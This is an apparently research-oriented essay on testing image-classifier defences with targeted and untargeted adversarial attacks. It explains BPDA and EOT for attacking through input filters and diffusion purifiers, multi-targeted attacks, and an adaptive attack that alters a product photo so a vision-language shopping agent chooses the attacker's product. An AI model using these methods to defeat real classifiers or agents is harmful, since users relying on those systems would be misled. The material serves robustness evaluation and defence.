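Suppose a filter's designer reports that a transferred attack produced its target label on 2% of images. This supports only the claim that an attacker with the same surrogate, method and budget would rarely get the chosen label. That can be useful if attackers cannot inspect or query the system and gain nothing from other errors. But to show that the filter helped, the designer also needs the rate without it. If the surrogate is a different network and the unfiltered rate is already 2%, the filter may have had no effect.

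A transfer test also requires an attack that works on its surrogate, the model used to build it. In the tests without filters in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, a targeted attack called AWT transferred to none of the other networks at 16/255, but it reached its target on only 13.6% of images on its ResNet-50 surrogate, and on none at 4/255. Its zero transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that the other networks resist targeted attacks.

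Even with both checks, a 2% targeted success rate doesn't imply 98% accuracy, as the Clarifai result shows. A better surrogate might also give a much higher rate, as it did against the eight filters, where the average rose from 2.4% to 80.9%. A high rate is much easier to interpret. If a transferred attack produces the target label on 80% of images, the defence has failed against an attacker who never saw it, and an attacker with full access can do at least as well by submitting the same images.

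## Attacking the filter and the classifier together

An attacker who has both the filter and the classifier can run the same targeted and untargeted attacks on the complete system, h(g(x)), instead of relying on transfer. These attacks need the system's gradient, but many filters make it useless. This is called gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though adversarial inputs still exist, so a tester who overlooks the masking will overestimate the filter's robustness.

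### Getting a gradient through the filter

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient. A step such as rounding can make it zero or undefined, a random step can make it change from run to run, and a long chain of computations can make it vanish or explode.

Rounding is the simplest case. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the pixel, even though a larger change would alter the output.

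**BPDA**, backward pass differentiable approximation, uses the real filter to compute the output and a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. Most filters return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, which gives

∇ₓ h(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ h(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

At each step, the attacker filters the current image, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses it to update the unfiltered one. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real filter has to stay in the forward calculation. When *Obfuscated Gradients* used a stand-in for the defence in the forward calculation as well, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

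**EOT**, expectation over transformation, deals with random filters. Let r stand for the filter's random choices. The attacker optimises the average output over r, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[h(gᵣ(x))] = E[∇ₓ h(gᵣ(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by running the filter several times on the same image and averaging the gradients. The attacker knows how the filter makes its random choices but not which ones it will make on the final image, so the perturbation has to work for most of the possible choices. Xie's random resizing had kept 98.3% accuracy under a DeepFool attack that didn't account for the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced its accuracy to 0% with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

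Attacking some filters requires both BPDA and EOT. ME-Net, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The original evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Adding EOT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15%. Removing the filter didn't improve the attack further, so the remaining robustness probably came from the retrained network.

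Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort, because an exact gradient is better where one exists. If neither works, an attacker can estimate the gradient from outputs alone. One of their attacks did this by trying 20,000 small changes to the input, and it cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% on a defence that deliberately masked its gradients.

### An untargeted claim refuted by a targeted attack

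Guo and colleagues tested five filters on ImageNet and considered only untargeted attacks. Two of the filters were 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression. The other three were:

- Cropping, which averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size.
- Total variance minimisation, which picks a random set of pixels and builds the simplest image consistent with them.
- Image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean pictures.

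They expected total variance minimisation and quilting to be the strongest defences because both are random and hard to differentiate. They argued that a median filter would probably be weak because an attacker can compute its gradient.

One test used a ResNet-50 retrained on filtered images. The network was attacked without the filter, and the attacked images were then filtered. The L2 norm of the perturbations averaged 6% of the image's L2 norm. The table shows accuracy.

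| Attack (untargeted) | Cropping | Total variance | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| BIM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| CW L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

*Obfuscated Gradients* reports that accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker knew the defence. That test used Inception v3 and a different measure of L2 distance, so the 0% isn't directly comparable with any one figure in the table. But it refutes the argument that randomness and missing gradients would stop attackers. In principle, an attacker needs EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG, and both against the other two filters.

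The attack that produced the 0% was targeted, with a random target class for each of 1,000 images. The result still refutes a claim of robustness to untargeted attacks, because every successful targeted attack also causes a misclassification.

### The goal that is scored and the loss that is optimised

An attack can optimise a targeted loss and still count towards an untargeted score. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) sets out three combinations of loss and score. Below, Z_k is the complete system's logit for class k, y is the correct class and t is the target class.

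| Attack | Loss to maximise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (max Z_k over all k ≠ y) − Z_y | Accuracy |
| Random-targeted | Z_t − Z_y, with t drawn once | Targeted success rate |
| Multi-targeted | Z_k − Z_y, in a separate run for each k ≠ y | Accuracy, counting an error in any run |

The random-targeted loss doesn't quite match the targeted score. Suppose an attack aimed at "red fox" leaves a husky photo with logits of 5 for "husky", 6 for "red fox" and 7 for "malamute". The loss is positive, so the photo is misclassified, but the classifier labels it "malamute". The CW loss suits a targeted score better because it compares the target's logit with the highest of the other logits.

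The untargeted loss has a different weakness. It always pushes towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, which can be a dead end. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show this with a diagram of an input that can only move along a line. Here is the same situation with invented numbers. Let the husky photo move a distance δ between −1 and 1, with

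Z_malamute − Z_husky = −0.5 + 0.4δ
Z_fox − Z_husky = −0.5 − 0.7δ

An untargeted attack that starts to the right of zero moves right, because "malamute" is the closer wrong class there. It stops at δ = 1, where "malamute" is still 0.1 behind the correct class, so the attack fails. An attack that starts to the left of zero moves to δ = −1 and succeeds, because "red fox" leads by 0.2 there. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. If the attacker instead runs one targeted attack for each wrong class, the one aimed at "red fox" moves left from any starting point and always succeeds.

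Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error was possible, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so an untargeted attack may miss more errors on the classifiers that look most robust.

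For a linear classifier and a convex set of allowed changes, a multi-targeted attack provably finds an error whenever one exists. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and ordinary PGD does better in some constructed cases. On Mądry's MNIST network, a carefully tuned untargeted PGD attack left 88.21% accuracy, slightly less than the 88.36% left by the multi-targeted attack.

### What one run per class costs

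A multi-targeted attack needs nine runs per image with ten classes, and 999 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At 100 steps per run, those 999 runs take 99,900 gradient calculations per image, and averaging over 20 random draws of a filter raises the number to almost two million.

Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Attacking nine such classes would need 18,000 calculations per image with the same settings. The ranking should come from the filter and classifier together, since a filter can change which wrong classes have the highest logits. This shortcut can still miss a class whose logit starts low but rises quickly as the image changes.

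### What multi-targeted attacks have found

Qin and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their own method addresses a kind of gradient masking that needs no filter. If adversarial training uses an attack with too few steps, the network can learn a very uneven loss surface on which gradients mislead the attacker. They measure this unevenness as the largest gap between the loss and a straight-line prediction of it:

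γ = max |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δᵀ∇ₓJ(x)|, over all δ within the budget

When training used one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps, it fell to around 0.1. Their method adds γ to the training loss, so that the network learns a smoother surface. These are the accuracies for the larger of their two network sizes:

| Training method | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
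| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE, which penalises curvature | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training is 0.3 points ahead of Qin's method under the untargeted attack and 3.0 points behind under the multi-targeted one. With 10,000 test images, the unpaired margin of error for a difference is about 1.4 points, so the first gap could be chance, but the second is well above the margin. Someone comparing only the untargeted scores could easily choose the weaker method.

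Multi-targeted attacks can expose much larger errors. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combined many two-way classifiers and used their redundancy as an error-correcting code. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed some steps that made the gradients unreliable, ran a multi-targeted attack and reduced accuracy to 5%. Both changes may have contributed to the drop.

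The original results already gave reason for doubt. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier could label more than one class correctly.

A targeted loss can also be easier to write. Another defence gave each class its own detector, which rejected images that didn't seem to belong to that class. Its designers tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker only has to fool the one for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class together with its own detector, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%.

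### Targeted runs inside AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, also uses targeted runs to measure untargeted accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four parts:

- One untargeted run of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- Nine targeted runs of APGD, each aimed at a different class.
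- Nine targeted runs of FAB, which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary.
- One run of Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients.

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet, they cover nine out of 999.

The targeted APGD runs maximise

−(Z_y − Z_t) / [Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2]

where Z₍₁₎, Z₍₃₎ and Z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The division matters because multiplying every logit by a large constant changes no prediction but can make the gradient of the usual training loss vanish. With this loss, the constant cancels out. The formula needs at least four classes, so a two-class or three-class test requires a different loss.

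Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and lowered the reported accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 points. AutoAttack is still only a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues note that it was run on four of the defences they studied and only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. For a filter without a usable gradient, a tester also has to add BPDA, or AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts may have little effect.

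### A procedure for testing both goals

One set of runs can provide both scores:

1. Fix the images, norm, budget and rule for choosing each target class in advance. Record clean accuracy with and without the filter.
2. Compute gradients for the complete system. Use exact derivatives where possible and BPDA only for steps that lack them. If the filter is random, average over several draws at every step.
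3. Run an untargeted attack and one targeted attack per wrong class on every image, with the same number of steps and random starts per run. If there are too many classes, use the highest-ranked wrong classes and always include the chosen target.
4. Add the results of filter-unaware attacks, because those images also lie within the budget.
5. For the untargeted score, count an image as correct only if it survives every run.
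6. For the targeted score, keep a version of the image that receives the target label if any run found one. Otherwise, keep the result of the run aimed at the target. Then count correct, target-class and other-class labels.
7. If the filter is random, use one set of draws to choose which attacked images to keep and a fresh set to score them.

Without randomness, this procedure guarantees that accuracy under the untargeted attack is no higher than under the targeted attack, as the ordering rule requires. It also allows more attempts per image for the untargeted goal, so the report should state how many runs each score uses.

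### Learned filters under adaptive attack

Few tests measure a filter against both targeted and untargeted adaptive attacks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, did so for two earlier learned filters on MNIST. With the APE-G filter, the CW attack caused errors on 99.90% of images when targeted and 98.07% when untargeted. With the HGD filter, the DDN attack caused errors on 100% in both cases. CW and DDN are both minimal-distortion attacks, so nearly total success is unsurprising. Comparing the distortion each goal required would have been more informative.

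Their results for their own filter, ARN, show how the two scores can differ when the targeted and untargeted attacks differ in quality. An attacker with full access ran targeted PGD for 40 steps with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and caused errors on 58.52% of images, which left accuracy at 41.48%. Untargeted PGD with BPDA, also for 40 steps, caused errors on only 24.65%, which left accuracy at 75.35%.

If both tests used the same budget, the true untargeted accuracy is at most 41.48%, so the untargeted attack missed many errors. This is probably because it used an approximate gradient, while the targeted attack used the exact one. ARN is also much weaker than it appeared in the filter-unaware test, where targeted PGD caused errors on less than 2% of images.

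A filter can even make a robust classifier less accurate under attack. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put each of three learned filters in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and attacked the filter and classifier together with untargeted PGD. Accuracy was 43.29% without a filter, 27.35% with APE-G, 13.71% with a smaller version of NRP, and 7.86% with HGD. Full-size NRP had been the most effective of the four filters against Naseer's transferred attacks at 16/255.

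A learned filter is itself a network that an attacker can fool. In one test, attacked images differed from the originals by an average L1 distance (the total size of the changes) of 7.51 before filtering and 18.68 after it, so the filter enlarged the perturbation. Training a filter on attacks against the complete system avoided most of the damage, but the resulting accuracy of 41.65% was still slightly below the accuracy without a filter.

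### Diffusion and energy-based purifiers

Purifiers that work in many small steps are difficult to attack because an exact gradient has to pass through every step. The usual calculation keeps every intermediate result in memory, and in Du and colleagues' tests it ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps. Their 2026 method stores only the image at each step and recomputes the other results during the backward pass. This keeps GPU memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time.

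They tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Two of them use diffusion models. The third uses an energy-based model, a network trained to give realistic images low energy. It purifies an image by taking 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy. All the attacks were untargeted and averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications. The table shows accuracy when the system's answer combines 50 purifications of each image.

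| Purifier | Clean | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The choice of gradient changes accuracy by more than 40 points for every purifier. BPDA probably does badly here because its simplest form assumes that the filter returns nearly the same image, but purifiers can alter the image substantially. Even with exact gradients, a separate attack for each wrong class might lower the scores further, but Du and colleagues did not run one. A single run of 100 steps can take several days for some of these purifiers, so running one for each of the nine wrong classes could take weeks.

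Random purifiers can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a filter leads to the correct label 95% of the time, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error will find one 99.4% of the time by chance. DiffPure's reported accuracy under DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and scored the saved images on fresh purifications, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% with 50.

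### Purifiers for agents

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues extended adaptive tests to an agent, a vision-language model that looks at a shop page and chooses one of five products. The targeted attack altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible amount, to make the agent choose it. The adaptive version ran for 60 steps through the defence, used BPDA for JPEG, and averaged over two noise draws per step for random defences.

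The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to regions that seem important to the model.

| Defence | Filter-unaware | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise elsewhere | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
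| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The diffusion purifiers keep much more accuracy than JPEG or random noise, even against an attacker who knows about them. The version with more noise does best but lowers accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the standard version. Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds. Two noise draws per step are also far fewer than the 20 Du and colleagues used.

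These scores come from a targeted attack but measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the agent chose the attacker's product. With JPEG, the agent chose a wrong product on 91.7% of pages, but on some of those pages it may have chosen one of the three wrong products the attacker wasn't promoting. The scores also don't measure the risk from an attacker who would accept any wrong product and could try altering each of the four wrong photos.

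Lin and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, on questions about text in photographs, with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on the attacked images was 22.8% without a defence and 87.6% with Divide-and-Conquer. The attackers didn't know about the purifier, so Divide-and-Conquer's adaptive scores cover only targeted attacks.

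## Targeted and untargeted scores on ImageNet

Targeted and untargeted scores can differ far more with 1,000 classes than with ten. Let k be the number of wrong classes that an attacker can produce on a given image without exceeding the budget. A perfect untargeted attack succeeds whenever k is at least 1. A perfect attack on a random target succeeds only if the target is one of those k classes. With C classes in total:

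untargeted error rate = share of images with k ≥ 1

random-target success rate = average of k / (C − 1)

If an attacker can make a classifier predict exactly one wrong class for each image, untargeted accuracy is 0% regardless of the number of classes. But the success rate with random targets is 11.1% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. An ImageNet classifier that an attacker can fool on every image could therefore look almost immune to attacks with random targets.

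### Which wrong classes are within reach

Attacked images are often misclassified as a class similar to the correct one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 attacked images that fooled a network other than the one used to build the attack. For 71% of them, the wrong label was among the fooled network's top five predictions for the original photo.

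They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check how often the wrong label stayed within the same group of animals. The last column below gives the chance that a uniformly random wrong class belongs to that group.

| Group | Classes in group | Errors that stayed in the group | Random target in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
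| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

So a random target for a cat photo is almost never another cat class, although about half of the wrong labels on cat photos were other cat classes. These attacks had to transfer between networks, and the PGD attacks had a large budget of 38/255, so the share of such errors could differ for an attacker with full access and a smaller budget.

Similar classes are also easier targets. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) computed a single perturbation for all photos of a class and required it to keep working under small random transformations. It made the classifier label toy poodles as Maltese dogs 99.8% of the time and perfume as a padlock 76.4% of the time. A perturbation computed without the transformations achieved 42.4% and 0.0%. These are only two pairs of classes, but they suggest that testing with a weak attack exaggerates how safe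 an image is from a dissimilar target.

### A network that denoises its own features

The two goals gave very different scores for a defence that filters inside the network instead of at the input. A network processes an image through a series of feature maps, grids that record where it has detected various patterns. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a small perturbation in the pixels produces strong, spurious activity in these maps. They added blocks that clean the maps between layers. Their best version replaces the features x_i at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

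y_i = (1/N) · Σ w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and N is the sum of the weights. The block then adds a learned transformation of this average to the original map, so that denoising doesn't erase useful detail. All the steps have usable gradients, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA or EOT.

Xie and colleagues combined the blocks with adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 16/255. They drew target classes uniformly at random for both the training attacks and the full-access test attacks. They reported accuracy rather than targeted success, which is how often an attack produces its target class.

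On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a ResNet-152 with four blocks had 55.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The same network without the blocks had 52.5% and 39.2%. Most of the robustness therefore came from adversarial training, and the blocks added about 3 points.

Qin and colleagues later attacked the published network with the same budget but an untargeted goal. Its accuracy under this attack was 7.5%. They also measured how often an attack made a network predict a randomly chosen target class. The table shows their results for three training methods. For the tests at 4/255, they retrained the first two networks.

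| Budget | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Qin and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
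| 16/255 | Qin and colleagues' method | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The attack's goal is the likeliest main cause of the difference between 42.6% and 7.5%, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Qin and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images, a different loss and optimiser, and 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The choice of images probably matters little, because clean accuracy was 65.3% in the first study and 66.8% in the second. More steps probably wouldn't close the gap either, since Xie and colleagues found that their attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. However, the random starts and the better-tuned attack may account for part of the difference.

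The equation A + T + O = 1 can't be used to combine the 42.6% correct with the 38.0% given the target label, because the two percentages come from different attacks on different sets of images. The remaining 19.4% therefore doesn't measure how many images received some other wrong label. The 38.0% can't be combined with the 7.5% either, because the 7.5% comes from an attack that had no target. The 38.0% alone shows only that accuracy under that random-target attack was at most 62.0%.

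### What 0.4% targeted success leaves out

At 4/255, the targeted attack made the denoising network give the target label on only 0.4% of images, but the untargeted attack with the same budget raised the network's error rate from 30.3% to 61.1%.

The formula for random targets helps reconcile these two results. A success rate of 0.4% means that the attack can reach an average of about four wrong classes per image (0.004 × 999). That is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed on many images, but a random target will almost always be one of the other 995 or so classes. At 16/255, the 38.0% success rate corresponds to about 380 classes. Both averages are probably too low, since a better attack might reach more classes. The first is also imprecise because it comes from four successes in 1,000 images. Its 95% interval is about two to ten classes.

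Which score is more useful for comparing networks depends on the budget. At 4/255, random-target success is almost the same for all three networks, while Qin and colleagues' method is 7.3 points ahead of adversarial training in untargeted accuracy, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. At 16/255, the untargeted accuracies are all close to zero and too similar to rank, but feature denoising is 5.8 points better than Qin and colleagues' method on random-target success, with about the same margin of error.

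Networks with similar untargeted accuracy can also differ in how many wrong classes an attacker can reach. Qin and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method that penalised the unevenness of the loss surface but not its slope. At 4/255, the resulting network had 41.3% untargeted accuracy, close to the 39.7% from adversarial training. But random-target attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against it, compared with 0.5% against the adversarially trained network. By the same estimate, an attacker could reach about 19 wrong classes per image instead of five. Someone worried about one particular wrong label would have reason to prefer the adversarially trained network, despite its slightly lower untargeted accuracy.

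A larger network with the same kind of feature denoising blocks won a 2018 contest with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers, even though the budget was 32/255 and an image counted as correct only if the network resisted all of them. This is compatible with the 7.5%, because the contest attackers did not know the defence and had to rely on attacks that transfer from other networks, whereas Qin and colleagues had full access to the network they attacked.

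They also question whether 16/255 is a sensible budget for ImageNet. In one photo of a bobsled, their attack erased the curb beside the track and drew faint objects on the white background. They argue that changes this visible no longer fit the usual idea of an adversarial example, which should look essentially the same as the original to a person. This weakens the case for treating 7.5% as a measure of robustness to imperceptible changes, but a claim that the network resists every change of up to 16/255 would still be false.

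### Adversarial Logit Pairing

A second ImageNet defence also had a high published accuracy under targeted attacks, but its score fell for a different reason. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network on clean and attacked versions of each photo and penalised differences between their logits:

training loss = J + λ · average of L(Z(x), Z(x'))

Here J is the usual loss for adversarial training, Z(x) and Z(x') are the logits for the clean and attacked photos, L measures the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the network represent both photos in nearly the same way, instead of only giving them the same label.

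They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 when the attacker had full access, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training without the penalty. The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy under a set of attacks that aimed at a random class or the least likely one and took at most 10 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the released network with the released evaluation code and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets, it reduced accuracy to 0.6% and had a targeted success rate of 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

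| Test at 16/255 | Goal | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Targeted | Up to 10 | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Targeted | Up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Untargeted | Up to 1,000 | 0.1% |

Switching from a targeted to an untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, because the longer targeted attack had already broken the network almost completely. The original test had stopped too soon. Plots of the loss around individual photos help explain why the attack needed more steps. Training had sometimes made the loss surface bumpier without removing the errors, so gradient descent took longer to find one.

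Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. This is plausible because their paper describes an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not directly refute the 27.9% measured on another network. Still, the released network withstood short attacks and failed under longer ones, so 10 steps is too few to support the original claim.

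By contrast, increasing the attack from 10 to 2,000 steps with random targets lowered the feature-denoising network's accuracy by 13.1 points but still left it at 42.6%. A high score under a targeted attack can therefore come from a weak attack or from a goal that is hard to achieve, and more steps fix only the first problem.

### Whether confusing two dog breeds should count

Both defences used targeted tests because some ImageNet classes are so similar that confusing them may not be a meaningful error. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports targeted results on ImageNet for this reason, giving the example of mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. Kannan and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for using only targeted attacks in both training and testing, and Xie and colleagues followed the same practice.

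Engstrom and colleagues, one of whom helped make the original recommendation, reply that it was about evaluating attacks. The recommendation doesn't extend to showing that a defence is secure, because showing that it resists attacks with random targets is weaker than showing that it resists every error.

They also object to using targeted attacks in adversarial training, because these attacks search for the change that best produces one chosen class rather than the change that most increases the correct class's loss. Such training may rarely cover the network's most likely errors. However, this can't fully explain the poor untargeted results at 16/255, since Qin and colleagues' method does not train on random targets and still reached only 6.1%.

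The complaint about dog breeds is reasonable. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign, and they recommend taking the class hierarchy into account. This matters much less when a dataset has only a few distinct classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) found that untargeted attacks on cat photos tend to produce the label "dog". Most users would call that a real mistake, even though cats and dogs are also similar.

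Random targets are a poor solution, though. An attack on a husky photo might fail to produce the random target "padlock", even though a different attack could have produced "airliner" or "street sign". If only errors outside the canine group matter, the test should accept any of the 870 classes outside that group, like the group attacks described earlier. A random target is just one of those classes, or occasionally another dog.

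The attacker has to look for a class outside the group from the start, with a loss that ignores the other dog breeds. An untargeted attack pushes the photo towards the nearest wrong class and may stop at "malamute", even if using a little more of the budget would have produced "airliner". Discarding that error because it stays within the group would wrongly count the photo as safe.

A tester can report both ordinary untargeted accuracy and accuracy when only errors outside the true class's group count. If the attacks are perfect, the second score is never lower than the first. The second score depends on how the tester draws the groups, so they should fix the groups before running the attacks. ImageNet's hierarchy is a convenient source of groups, but it sorts classes by meaning rather than by the harm of confusing them, so it can place a poisonous mushroom close to an edible one.

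### What leaderboards and recent papers report

Current ImageNet evaluations mostly report untargeted accuracy at 4/255. The main leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), lists each model's clean and robust accuracy but no targeted success rate. The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in the table in its software package is 59.68%. An undefended ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

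The leaderboard measures robustness with AutoAttack, whose targeted runs count towards the untargeted score. Croce and Hein aim these runs at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. For a husky, several of those classes are likely to be other dogs, whereas a random-target test would usually pick a class that isn't a dog.

Croce and Hein chose targeted runs partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory with that many classes. The targeted version only compares the correct class with one other. It also gave lower accuracy than five untargeted runs in 29 of 32 comparisons. For APGD, the targeted version did better in 35 of 36.

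Most of the filters discussed earlier could not appear on this leaderboard, because Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. These rules exclude rounding, random resizing and diffusion purifiers. An AutoAttack score for such a filter is comparable with the leaderboard scores only if the attack also gets past any gradient masking.

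*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers. The 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy, and the newest dated from 2024. Their clean accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture. Bunzel recommends publishing this difference with every robustness result, but doesn't add a targeted score.

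Even two untargeted scores for the same model can differ. Bunzel gives the model MeanSparse Swin-L 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, making it the most robust on ImageNet. RobustBench's package lists it third, at 58.92%, probably because the leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model.

Recent papers follow the same pattern. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a training method, reports AutoAttack results on ImageNet at 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy of four robust classifiers on clean images, under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, also at 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% on 1,000 images. They give no targeted success rate. Targeted rates remain more common in studies of attacks, such as the 2026 tests of transfer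 between filters.

These scores therefore don't show how often an attack can produce one particular wrong label. A model with 59.68% robust accuracy might almost never produce that label under attack, or might produce it on many of the images it gets wrong. Qin and colleagues' results at 4/255 suggest that attacks with random targets would rarely succeed, perhaps less than 1% of the time. But an average over random targets is a poor guide to the success rate for a target that closely resembles the image, and the only way to measure that rate is to run a separate attack with that target.

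## Checking scores that look wrong

Some combinations of scores are impossible if the attacks work properly, and others are unlikely enough to justify rerunning the attack. The five checks below are in the order a tester should run them, because the rest are hard to interpret if an attack fails the first. Passing all five does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist.

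### 1. An undefended model keeps its accuracy

An attack with full access to an ordinary network and a reasonable budget should bring the network's accuracy close to zero. The targeted CW attack in Lindqvist's 2021 paper fails this check because it lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%. Similar attacks in Xu and colleagues' short note reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less, so the 84.0% is not evidence that targeted attacks are weak.

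The cause is unknown. The untargeted version of the attack came from the same toolkit, CleverHans, and reduced accuracy to 8.5%, so the toolkit was not completely broken. Incorrectly supplied target labels or unsuitable settings could explain the result, but the published figures cannot confirm either.

The MNIST results raise similar doubts. Every targeted attack left the undefended classifier with at least 96.4% accuracy. Untargeted PGD left 90.7% after 40 steps, the same as one-step FGSM. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) had reported 10.0% accuracy under FGSM with the same budget. Lindqvist switched FGSM from CleverHans to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox between the two papers, which may explain that difference. But PGD came from IBM's toolbox both times, and the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers under PGD still changed from 32.7% to 10.9%.

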